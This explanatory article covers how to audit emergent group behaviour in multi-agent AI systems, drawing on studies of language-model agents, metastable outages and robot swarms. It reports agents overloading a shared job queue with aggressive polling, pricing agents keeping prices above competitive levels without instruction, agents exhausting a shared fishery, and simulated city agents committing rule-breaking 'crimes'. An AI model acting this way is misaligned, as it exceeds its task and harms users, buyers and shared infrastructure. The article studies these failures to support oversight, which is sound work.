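# Auditing emergent collective behaviour in multi-agent AI systems

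## What a collective audit looks for and why testing agents one by one misses it

A collective audit is a structured examination of a group of AI agents. The auditor looks for unintended behaviour in the group as a whole and judges it against criteria stated beforehand. Most AI testing checks a single system for errors, harmful output or resistance to misuse. The developer then releases many copies of that system, which interact with one another and with other developers' agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact.

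Concern about emergent misbehaviour is older than language models. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), Mogul expected that as software grew more complex, connected and widely spread, it would increasingly behave in unwanted ways that were hard to predict from its components. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that making every AI agent safe does not make the collection safe. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, drew the same general lesson from several security incidents in 2025 and 2026. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, add that agents which each pursue their own objective competently can still produce an inefficient, biased or unstable result together. Their paper argues for a research programme and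 relies on other people's experiments, but a small calculation can show that such results are possible.

### Agents, networks and collective behaviour

An agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings, decides and acts with some independence. Many current agents consist of a large language model (a program trained on text that can plan and write) and software that lets it use tools. Such an agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. Much simpler agents also exist, such as the small robots of swarm robotics, a field where engineers have studied group failures for three decades.

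A loosely coupled network is a set of agents with no central controller that affect one another through messages, shared resources or a shared environment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian Government, counts any channel through which one agent affects another as a link. A link may be a structured call between programs, a message in ordinary language, or a file that both agents read and write. The agents need not address each other or have any information that the others exist. Ants coordinate in this indirect way when they follow scent trails that other ants have left.

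The population is all the agents in the network under test, with their number, models, instructions and connections. Fifty running copies of one program count as fifty agents because each has its own context and acts separately. Collective behaviour is a pattern in what the whole population does, such as agreement, overload or a price level, and it can be harmless. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) found that when thousands of AI agents began using a small public wiki in June 2026, most of the structure in what they wrote came from simply copying whatever was on the page.

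### A worked example: retries after an outage

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a minute and each agent sends it 9 new requests a minute. When a request fails, the agent replaces it with two more in the next minute, perhaps because its instructions call for both a retry and an alternative route. The server then goes down for one minute and comes back at full capacity.

Write n for the number of agents and F for the number of requests that fail in a given minute. Every request fails during the outage, so F starts at 9n. In the next minute the server receives the usual 9n requests plus two for each failure. It handles 1,000 of these and the rest fail:

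F(next minute) = 9n + 2F − 1,000, or zero if that comes out negative.

The backlog grows when the new figure is larger than the old one, which happens when 9n + 2F − 1,000 > F, or F > 1,000 − 9n. The right-hand side is the server's spare capacity in normal running. Since F starts at 9n, the backlog grows if 9n > 1,000 − 9n, or n > 55.6, so a group of 55 agents recovers but a group of 56 does not.

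| Agents | Failures during the outage | Failures in each following minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 50 | 450 | 350, 150, 0 |
| 55 | 495 | 485, 465, 425, 345, 185, 0 |
| 56 | 504 | 512, 528, 560, 624, 752, 1,008 and rising |

The gap between F and the tipping value doubles every minute, whether F starts above or below it. With 55 agents, F starts 10 below the tipping value of 505, and the failures stop in the sixth minute. With 56 agents, F starts 8 above the tipping value of 496, and ten minutes later nearly 8,700 requests a minute are failing, even though the server has had no fault since the outage ended.

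An auditor who ran this outage with 1, 10 and 50 agents would record three passes. Recovery takes one minute with 1 or 10 agents and three minutes with 50, so it seems to slow only gradually as agents are added. An ordinary capacity check would also miss the problem, because 56 agents normally send 504 requests a minute, about half of what the server can take, and even 111 agents would stay within its capacity. Yet a system of 56 to 111 agents can run smoothly for months and then stay overloaded indefinitely after one bad minute.

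The length of the outage matters as much as the number of agents. If the server stays down for two minutes, 27n requests fail in the second minute (9n new ones and 18n replacements). By the same comparison, the threshold is then 28 agents, so the population of 50 that passed the first test would fail this one.

Engineers who run large computer systems know this kind of breakdown well. Bronson, Charapko and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, named it a metastable failure, in which a system stays in a bad state after the trigger has gone, with no hardware failure, configuration error or software bug to blame. The root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable, such as retrying failed requests. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give the example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests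 a second and is receiving 700. Interference cuts its capacity to 600, retries push the load to 1,400, and the overload remains when full capacity returns. They attribute 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to such failures. Metastable failures are still rare. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by employees of a large cloud provider, credits the usual protective mechanisms with preventing or limiting the vast majority of cloud failures.

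Language-model agents can overload a shared resource even without an initial outage. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other means of coordinating, the agents set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. The mechanism differs slightly from the one in the worked example because the agents came up with the aggressive behaviour themselves rather than following a fixed retry rule.

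### What "emergent" means

In a collective audit, a behaviour is emergent if it arises from interaction between agents and none of them displays it when tested alone. The result of testing an agent alone depends on the test conditions. An agent with sole use of the server, which handles 1,000 requests a minute, recovers at once from a one-minute outage. The same agent never recovers if the server's capacity is cut to one agent's share among 56, just under 18 requests a minute. The agent has the same dangerous rule in both tests, but the normal single-agent test leaves out the condition that the other agents create, in this case a server with too little spare capacity.

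Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the idea a formal definition. Let S be a specification, a yes-or-no test of whether behaviour is acceptable. Let π₁ to π_N be the policies of the N agents, meaning the rules by which each chooses its actions, and let π be the policy of all of them acting together. The system has an emergent property when

S(π) ≠ S(π₁) ∧ … ∧ S(π_N),

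where ∧ means "and". The verdict on the group differs from the verdict that a tester would reach by examining each agent and requiring all of them to pass. The inequality runs in both directions, so it also covers two robots that together lift a load neither could lift alone. An auditor mostly looks for the opposite case, in which every agent passes and the group fails.

Altmann and colleagues show this on a small grid with two rooms and one doorway. Two simulated agents each have a target in the opposite room, and each has learned or computed a shortest path without the other present. They start at equal distances from the door, arrive together and block each other until the run stops at its limit of 30 steps. In another layout the only harm is wasted effort, because one agent trails the other to every coin and never collects any. They trace both effects to how the designer divides up the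 task. The global specification is for the pair to reach all the targets quickly, while the local ones are for each agent to reach its own nearest target quickly, without regard to the other agent. Changing the step costs, or sending one agent on a short detour, ended the blockage, and both agents reached their targets within an average of 13 to 17 steps. These are toy settings with two agents, but any network without a central controller also divides one global goal into many local ones.

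*Types and Forms of Emergence* (Fromm, 2005) reports David Chalmers's distinction between strong and weak emergence. A strongly emergent property cannot be deduced even in principle from the laws that govern the parts, while a weakly emergent one is merely unexpected given those laws. Mark Bedau's narrower definition of weak emergence requires that the property can be derived from the behaviour of the parts, but only by simulation. Altmann and colleagues use Fromm's own scale, which sorts emergence into four types by how the group's state feeds back on its members.

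| Type | Feedback from the group to its members | Examples | Predictability, according to Fromm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Simple or nominal | None | The function of a program; the pressure of a gas | Predictable |
| II. Weak | One simple kind, damping or amplifying | Ants foraging; a market bubble | Predictable in principle, though not in every detail |
| III. Multiple | Many kinds at once, often with learning | Cooperation in repeated games; ecosystems after catastrophes | Chaotic or not predictable |
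| IV. Strong | Across several levels or systems | The origin of life; culture | Not predictable even in principle |

The retry overload belongs to type II, in its unstable, amplifying form, because failed requests raise the total load, which makes more requests fail. It hardly counts as emergent by Bedau's stricter test, since a few lines of algebra can replace the simulation. Altmann and colleagues place most multi-agent systems in types II and III and concentrate on type III, where agents adapt to one another and prediction is hardest. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on the definitions and that some draw the categories differently.

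Type II failures are serious enough to justify an audit, even though they are not emergent in the strong sense. An auditor can in principle derive them from what the agents do, so measuring the agents first has some value.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but cannot fit their actions together to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, which in their set-up meant pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which meant pulling left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the models with it failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). Either convention would have worked if both cars had followed it. The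 models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about others.

They do not expect the same of conflict, which involves agents whose objectives differ but overlap. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. War and the exhaustion of a shared fishery both fit the definition. A milder case is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This benefits the user, but if every assistant does it, nobody can find a table.

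Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group do not want, as when competing sellers keep prices up. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and according to investigations that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Pricing software can learn to collude without being told to, because colluding is profitable.

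Only some of these failures are unintended. Miscoordination always is, since by definition the agents fall short of a goal they share. Conflict is unintended when each owner gave an agent a reasonable task and the combination caused the damage, but not when somebody deploys agents to threaten or extort. Collusion is unintended when pricing agents drift into it, but a cartel that its operators ordered is a matter for the competition authorities. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. One of them, multi-agent security, includes deliberate attacks by groups of agents and belongs largely to security testing. The two closest to the purpose of a collective audit are network effects, in which small changes in agents or their connections transform the behaviour of the group, and destabilising dynamics, in which systems that respond to one another form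 feedback loops.

The same event can be classified differently depending on who owns the agents. In the retry example, the overload is miscoordination if one company runs all 56 agents for a common purpose, but conflict over a shared resource if 56 customers own one each. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so an auditor can find the overload without classifying it, though the classification affects who can fix it.

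### The parts of a collective audit

In 2025, Reid and colleagues described the governance of language-model multi-agent systems as a field with emerging principles but no established standards. The parts of an audit still have a natural order, and the server example shows what each one contributes.

1. Criteria. The auditor decides what would count as a failure of the group and states it as a measurable limit, for example that failed requests must return to zero within ten minutes of a one-minute outage. A criterion about single agents, such as "retries after an error", would pass every agent in the example.

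2. Population. The auditor chooses how many agents to test, built on which models, with what instructions and connections. The gap between 55 and 56 agents shows how much can hang on this choice, and a real population is rarely so uniform.

3. Search. A population that is safe under one set of conditions may fail under another, as the two-minute outage showed. The auditor therefore has to look for the triggers, and cannot try them all. For metastable failures in particular, Bronson and colleagues left it as an open problem how to build systems that withstand the ones nobody has seen yet.

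4. Prediction. From two measurements on a single agent, 9 requests a minute and two replacements per failure, an auditor can calculate the threshold before running any large test, and then spend the effort on populations near it. This works so neatly because the agents follow a fixed rule and affect one another only through the total load.

5. Confirmation. A failure in a group test may have an ordinary cause, such as a server that never properly restarted. The auditor repeats the run with one thing changed. If each failed request produces one replacement instead of two, the backlog of 56 agents shrinks by 496 a minute and soon disappears. If each agent gets a full-sized server of its own, every one of them recovers at once. Together the two repeats place the cause in the retry rule combined with the sharing.

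6. Transfer to deployment. Real agents may wait before retrying, give up, or change their behaviour as conditions worsen, and the real server may have other users. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulation towards live use, so that any harm stays small while the evidence accumulates. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments.

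How much of this an auditor can do depends on who controls the network. Reid and colleagues, in their 2026 framework, distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single owner can list the whole population of agents, copy it and switch parts of it off, while an auditor on the open internet may not even be able to count the agents.

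## Collective behaviours found in groups of language-model agents

Most of the evidence about groups of language-model agents comes from laboratory experiments, with much less from the field. In the laboratory, researchers can count the agents, copy them and test one alone. Agents in these experiments have settled on shared conventions, followed majorities, exhausted resources and kept prices high, all without being instructed to.

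### Shared conventions and group bias

The naming game is a standard experiment on how conventions form. Two agents from a population meet at random, each picks a name from the same list, and both score points if the names match. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents, each group made up of copies of one model (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The names were ten letters of the alphabet, listed in random order. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Agents remembered their last five encounters, and their prompts did not mention a wider population.

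With all four models, each population came to use a single letter, and with three of them this took about 15 rounds or fewer. Groups of 200 agents also settled on one letter. But over 20 to 40 runs per model, some letters won far more often than others, partly because individual agents preferred them. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most started with A, and the group settled on A.

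A group can also acquire a bias that its members lack. Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and recorded thousands of first choices by agents with empty memories. None of the four models showed a statistically significant preference, yet groups of each model tended to agree on M.

The bias arises through the agents' memories. After a match, an agent almost always repeats the successful letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switches to its partner's. Neither habit favours Q or M, but a preference appears when an agent has failed twice with different letters. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q, and met the other letter each time, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. An unbiased agent would choose Q equally often with the letters swapped, but this one did so in only 45.1%. Across the most likely histories, the share of agents choosing M was 50.8% in the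 first encounter, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third. Each match on M then adds more M's to other agents' memories, until the whole group uses it. Testing one agent could have revealed the bias only if the tester had supplied invented histories of past encounters.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters with eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman". They used Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B and ran each pair 1,000 times in groups of 24. To make so many runs practical, they measured how likely each model was to pick each word for every possible memory, then simulated agents that drew from those probabilities. The simulated groups closely matched groups of real model agents.

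Interaction sometimes strengthened an individual bias, sometimes created one and sometimes reversed it. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Models with nearly the same individual preference could also end up on opposite sides: groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". Larger groups gave more predictable results. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose with the number of agents:

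| Agents | Runs ending on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

"Bias" here means a departure from an even choice or from the agents' own first preference. Settling on one word in a game does not discriminate against anyone, so the result mainly shows that testing agents individually for bias can miss what a group will do.

Agreement does not depend on rewarding the agents with points. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) found that 24 GPT-4o agents reached consensus without rewards. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) used meaningless five-letter labels and a prompt that mentioned neither a reward nor a goal of agreeing. Researchers dispute whether such agreement is emergent. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that it cannot be distinguished from models repeating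 their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds by pointing to the bias that appears in groups of unbiased agents.

Once a population has a convention, it usually keeps it unless some agents refuse to follow it. Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always used the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that could convert everyone else. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. With language models, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. The 2% came from a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, where one committed agent was enough. The 67% came from Llama 2, where the committed agents had to outnumber the rest. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The Llama 3 agents remembered three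 encounters instead of five, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show that no single threshold is safe for all models.

### Majority-following

Agents in the naming game see one partner at a time, whereas those in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) see the whole group. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time then sees a list of the others' current choices and chooses again. It has no memory of earlier rounds, and its prompt contains no instruction to agree with anyone.

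Let m be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second, so a 30 to 20 split among 50 agents gives m = 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. For all of them except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent picks the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. This is the agent's response function, the measured probability that it acts in a certain way given what it sees its neighbours do. At an even split it gives 50%, which is pure chance. The number β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly a majority pulls the agent.

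With a 30 to 20 split and β = 2, the next agent joins the majority with a probability of 69%. This is more than the 60% who already support it, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the probability is only 55%, so the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is β = 1. Full agreement needs a higher β, because otherwise a few agents keep switching back. De Marzo and colleagues put the required β at about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

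For most models, β falls as the group grows, while the value needed for agreement rises. The two are equal at a critical group size, beyond which the expected time to agree grows exponentially. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The direct runs were consistent with this. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed in all 20 runs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in none. When the experimenters split a group of 150 Llama 3 agents each time it failed to agree, it ended up as smaller groups that stayed together.

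In August 2026, a press article about the study, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still coordinate in groups of 1,000 agents. The evidence for that number is modest. The preprint includes one run of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents, and the figure for Claude is based on its measured majority force, which was still above the threshold at 1,000. De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

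Researchers disagree about why larger groups fail to agree. De Marzo and colleagues found that the models could count entries in a list about equally well at any length, and concluded that the social setting weakened the pull of the majority. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), which reproduced the result, attributes the failure to how agents read the list. Agents recognised a strong majority at every group size but had more trouble with a narrow one as the list grew. If that is right, giving agents a tally instead of a list could remove the limit.

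Majorities can also hold agents to positions that they would not otherwise take. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with real opinions, using nine models, 100 pairs of opposing positions and groups of 50 agents. They added a second number, h, to the formula to represent the model's own lean, so that m becomes m + h. When groups of Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly split, they always moved to "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% of the agents started on "biological sex classification", the group stayed there in almost every run. Groups of the same model always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however uneven the starting split.

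A group can get stuck in this way when β is large and h is small. By this calculation, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents on about 60%, and groups of GPT-5-mini agents on about 30%. Runs that started with 95% of the agents on the wrong side confirmed the boundary between these pairs and the rest. A temporary push can be enough to get a group stuck. Adding 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones flipped the group on the gender question, and it stayed flipped after the stubborn agents left. On some other pairs, fewer than 10% stubborn agents would be enough.

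In that paper's title, "misalignment" means that a group holds the opposite of its own usual preference. This is not always the opposite of what people would want, since one of the pairs is cats and dogs. The agents saw no arguments and did not know their own earlier answers. In less artificial settings, agents still respond to how many others do something. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) found that agents pass on political posts in cascades once enough of their contacts have shared them.

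### Overuse of shared resources

GovSim is a simulation in which five agents live off a shared resource. Piatti, Jin and colleagues built three versions in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). The simplest is a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

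Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double in number up to that limit. Each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons instead, the first catch leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80, and the second leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons and empty the lake. A single agent taking 12 tons a month from its own lake would not deplete it, because the remaining 88 tons would grow back to 100.

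Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, running each five times in each of the three versions. The resource survived the full 12 months in 53% of runs with GPT-4o, 47% with Claude 3 Opus, 40% with GPT-4 Turbo, 20% with Qwen-110B and 7% with GPT-4. It never survived that long with the other ten models, many of which exhausted it in the first month. Conversation between the agents, which was mostly negotiation, reduced overuse by 21%. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to cooperate, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

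Piatti and colleagues trace most of these failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. An auditor can test for this in a single agent, so not all the failures are emergent in the sense that matters for a collective audit. Consistent with this explanation, the resource lasted significantly longer when agents were asked to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. The newcomer result is better evidence of a group problem, because the four original agents used the most successful model in the study.

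Other researchers have since used the simulation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reran it, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used it with groups of three and five agents built on GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-32B and Llama 3.3. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used simpler games in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* and found that selfish strategies took over in larger groups when users copied whichever agents earned the most.

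Willis and colleagues also mention a real case in which crawlers competing to download training data for language models took down some small code-hosting sites. The crawlers' combined traffic resembled a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with requests, but nobody intended one. The evidence is anecdotal, since their one-sentence account does not give the number of crawlers or the load from each. The overload resembles the flooded job queue in Anthropic's experiment, although crawlers can cause this kind of overload by following fixed rules, with no language model making decisions.

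### Price coordination without instruction

Before language models could set prices, economists had found that simpler pricing programs could learn to keep prices high. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs, which estimate the long-run value of each action by trial and error, compete in a simulated market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) explains that the programs learned to set prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with several periods of low prices. This took a long and costly training period, so many economists doubted that it would happen in practice.

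Language models need no such training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents each sell one product for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and kept notes for its next turn. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting that they cooperate. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

In units where making the product costs 1, the competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, is 1.47. The monopoly price, which one owner of both products would charge, is 1.92. In 21 runs with each of two prompts, the agents priced above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 when the prompt included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. They were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, when the prompt only repeated that profit came first.

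GPT-4 had passed an earlier test as the only seller in a market, finding the most profitable price in all three runs and earning 99% of the possible profit in nearly every later period. A high price is the correct answer to that test. It harms buyers only when there are rivals who should be competing the price down, so a single-agent test of pricing skill cannot detect this harm.

The agents' notes suggested that they feared a price war. To test whether this fear affected pricing, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than before, which is evidence that the fear helped cause the high prices and wasn't just something the model wrote.

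Differences between sellers can weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents built on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights. Two agents instructed to pursue long-run profit kept prices 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less market data. With more sellers, all pursuing long-run profit, prices were 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. Pairing two sizes of the same model still kept prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

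The way a seller connects the model to the market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a more competitive market, in which buyers always choose the cheaper of two identical products. Most conventional pricing programs end up charging close to cost in this market. Language-model agents that set a price every period and could see the rival's full price history kept prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and set a range of prices for 25 periods at a time moved towards the competitive level. An auditor who examined only the model and the prompt could therefore miss what determines prices.

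None of this proves illegal collusion, so Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion". Keppo and colleagues note that sellers have only recently begun to use language models for pricing, so there is little public data from real markets. For now, the field evidence comes from older software, such as the pricing programs that raised margins at German petrol stations.

### Incidents and long-running simulations

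The 2010 Flash Crash is a well-documented failure of interacting programs outside the laboratory, though none of them used a language model. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss. A joint staff report by the two US market regulators started its explanation with a fund's automated program that sold about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The program set its selling speed by the trading volume of the previous minute and ignored the price. High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Futures prices steadied after the exchange halted trading in them for five seconds. This feedback loop is plausible and fits the trading records, but how much it contributed to the crash remains disputed.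 In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel.

For groups of language-model agents, 2026 brought simulations that ran for days or weeks. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* is a simulated city whose agents have lasting memories, vote on proposals and can use about 120 tools, some of which break the city's rules. Huxiu's *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results of five parallel 15-day runs with ten agents each:

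| Model | Outcome | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All ten agents alive at the end | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | City lasted the full 15 days | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | All dead within 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | All dead on day 7, out of energy | 2 |
| Mixed models | Three agents alive at the end | Not given |

These measurements come from only one city per model. In the naming game of Flint and colleagues, groups of ten GPT-4o agents settled on "African" in 72% of runs and on "White" in the rest, so a single run would have had a 28% chance of showing the less common result. The figures also do not show how one agent would behave alone in the city, so the deaths from lack of energy could be ten individual failures rather than a collective one. Headlines such as Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* add a motive that a count of crimes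 and deaths cannot establish. Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that autonomous AI needs formally verified safety architecture, because it sells verified and governed agents.

Agents also interact on public platforms. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues cite research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found patterns typical of human social networks. Records from such platforms can show what a population did, but without a controlled comparison they are weaker evidence of why. The small public wiki of June 2026 is a partial exception, since researchers could trace most of its structure to copying.

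### Repeats on newer models

Many of the original experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Later studies have found similar behaviour in newer models, though not always with the same set-up.

| Behaviour | Models in the original study | Newer or additional models | Later study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group bias in the naming game | Llama 2, 3 and 3.1; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B | Flint and colleagues |
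| Majority-following | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, Claude 3 and 3.5, Llama 3 | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Selfish use of shared goods | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and others | GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Willis and colleagues |
| Prices above the competitive level | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 | Fish and colleagues |
| Prices above the competitive level | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini | Keppo and colleagues |

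The pricing result has been retested on the model closest to today's best. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Over 21 runs the average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive price of 1.47. Most of the other newer models in the table are small, cheap versions, and several ran with little or no reasoning. The opinion experiments, for example, set GPT-5-mini to minimal effort and switched off Gemini's thinking. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so even the pricing retest used a model about a year behind the best now available.

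## How robot swarms fail as a group

Swarm robotics adds evidence about what happens when some agents malfunction, whereas in most of the experiments with language models every agent worked properly. In a swarm, many robots follow local rules, without central control, to produce a group result. Researchers have deliberately disabled parts of individual robots and measured how this affected the rest of the swarm.

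### The claim that swarms are robust

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, objected that researchers asserted that swarms were robust more often than they tested it. The usual argument is that a swarm has no leader whose loss would stop everything and has plenty of robots to take over from any that break. Winfield and Nembrini also found that "robust" could mean at least five things: that the swarm has no single point of failure, that its robots are simple and therefore reliable, that it copes with a noisy environment, that it tolerates robots that stop working, or that it tolerates robots whose faults work against the group. A swarm can tolerate robots that stop working but still fail when faulty robots work against the group.

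Winfield and Nembrini examined the claim using failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method. The analyst lists every way a component can fail, works out how each failure would affect the whole system, and grades the effects by severity. The method suits swarms well because the robots are identical and share no central equipment, so the list only has to cover the faults of one robot. The analyst then asks what would happen if a small number of robots had each fault. Winfield and Nembrini defined a small number as under 5% of the swarm.

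One example is a swarm that surrounds a beacon, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill. Each robot regularly broadcasts its identity and those of its neighbours over short-range radio. If it loses contact with a neighbour that few of its other neighbours can still hear, it turns back, because the lost contact suggests that it is leaving the swarm. Robots that can see the beacon turn back after any lost contact, and this difference moves the whole swarm towards the beacon.

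Winfield and Nembrini checked six faults against five group behaviours: staying together, keeping the radio network connected, moving to the beacon, avoiding obstacles and surrounding the beacon.

| Fault in a few robots | Effect on the swarm | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | The robots stay in the radio network but cannot move, so they anchor the swarm | Serious for the three behaviours that require the swarm to move |
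| Radio | The robots wander off | Minor |
| Avoidance sensors | The robots may hit obstacles or the beacon | Minor |
| Beacon sensor | Almost none | None |
| Control software | The robots wander off or, at worst, stand still and anchor the swarm | Serious for the same three behaviours, otherwise minor |
| Everything, such as a power failure | The robots become obstacles that the others avoid | None |

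Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, 9 had minor effects and 6 had serious effects. All six serious cases involved a robot that could not move but still communicated. A robot with failed motors keeps broadcasting, so when the others move away they lose contact with it and turn back. This is a partial failure, a fault that stops an agent from doing its job but leaves it able to influence others. A robot that fails completely drops out of the radio network, and the others steer around it.

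A small formula shows why this matters for the size of a swarm. Let p₁ be the probability that a robot's motors have failed and p₆ the probability that it is completely dead. If a single motor failure stops the swarm, but one working robot is otherwise enough, the reliability of N robots is roughly

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ.

The first term is the probability that no robot has failed motors, and the second is the probability that all of them are dead. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, reliability is 99.6% for 3 robots, 99.0% for 10 and 90.5% for 100. Adding robots soon makes it almost impossible that all of them are dead, but each one adds another chance of a partial failure. Winfield and Nembrini warn that both of the model's assumptions are too simple. Their analysis covers broken components but not design flaws, such as the logic errors that automated testing can find. They still concluded that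 swarms can be called robust, provided that designers deal with partial failures.

### Ten robots and a beacon

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield used physical robots to study how swarms fail. The ten robots were e-pucks, a small wheeled model common in research laboratories, and they had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon.

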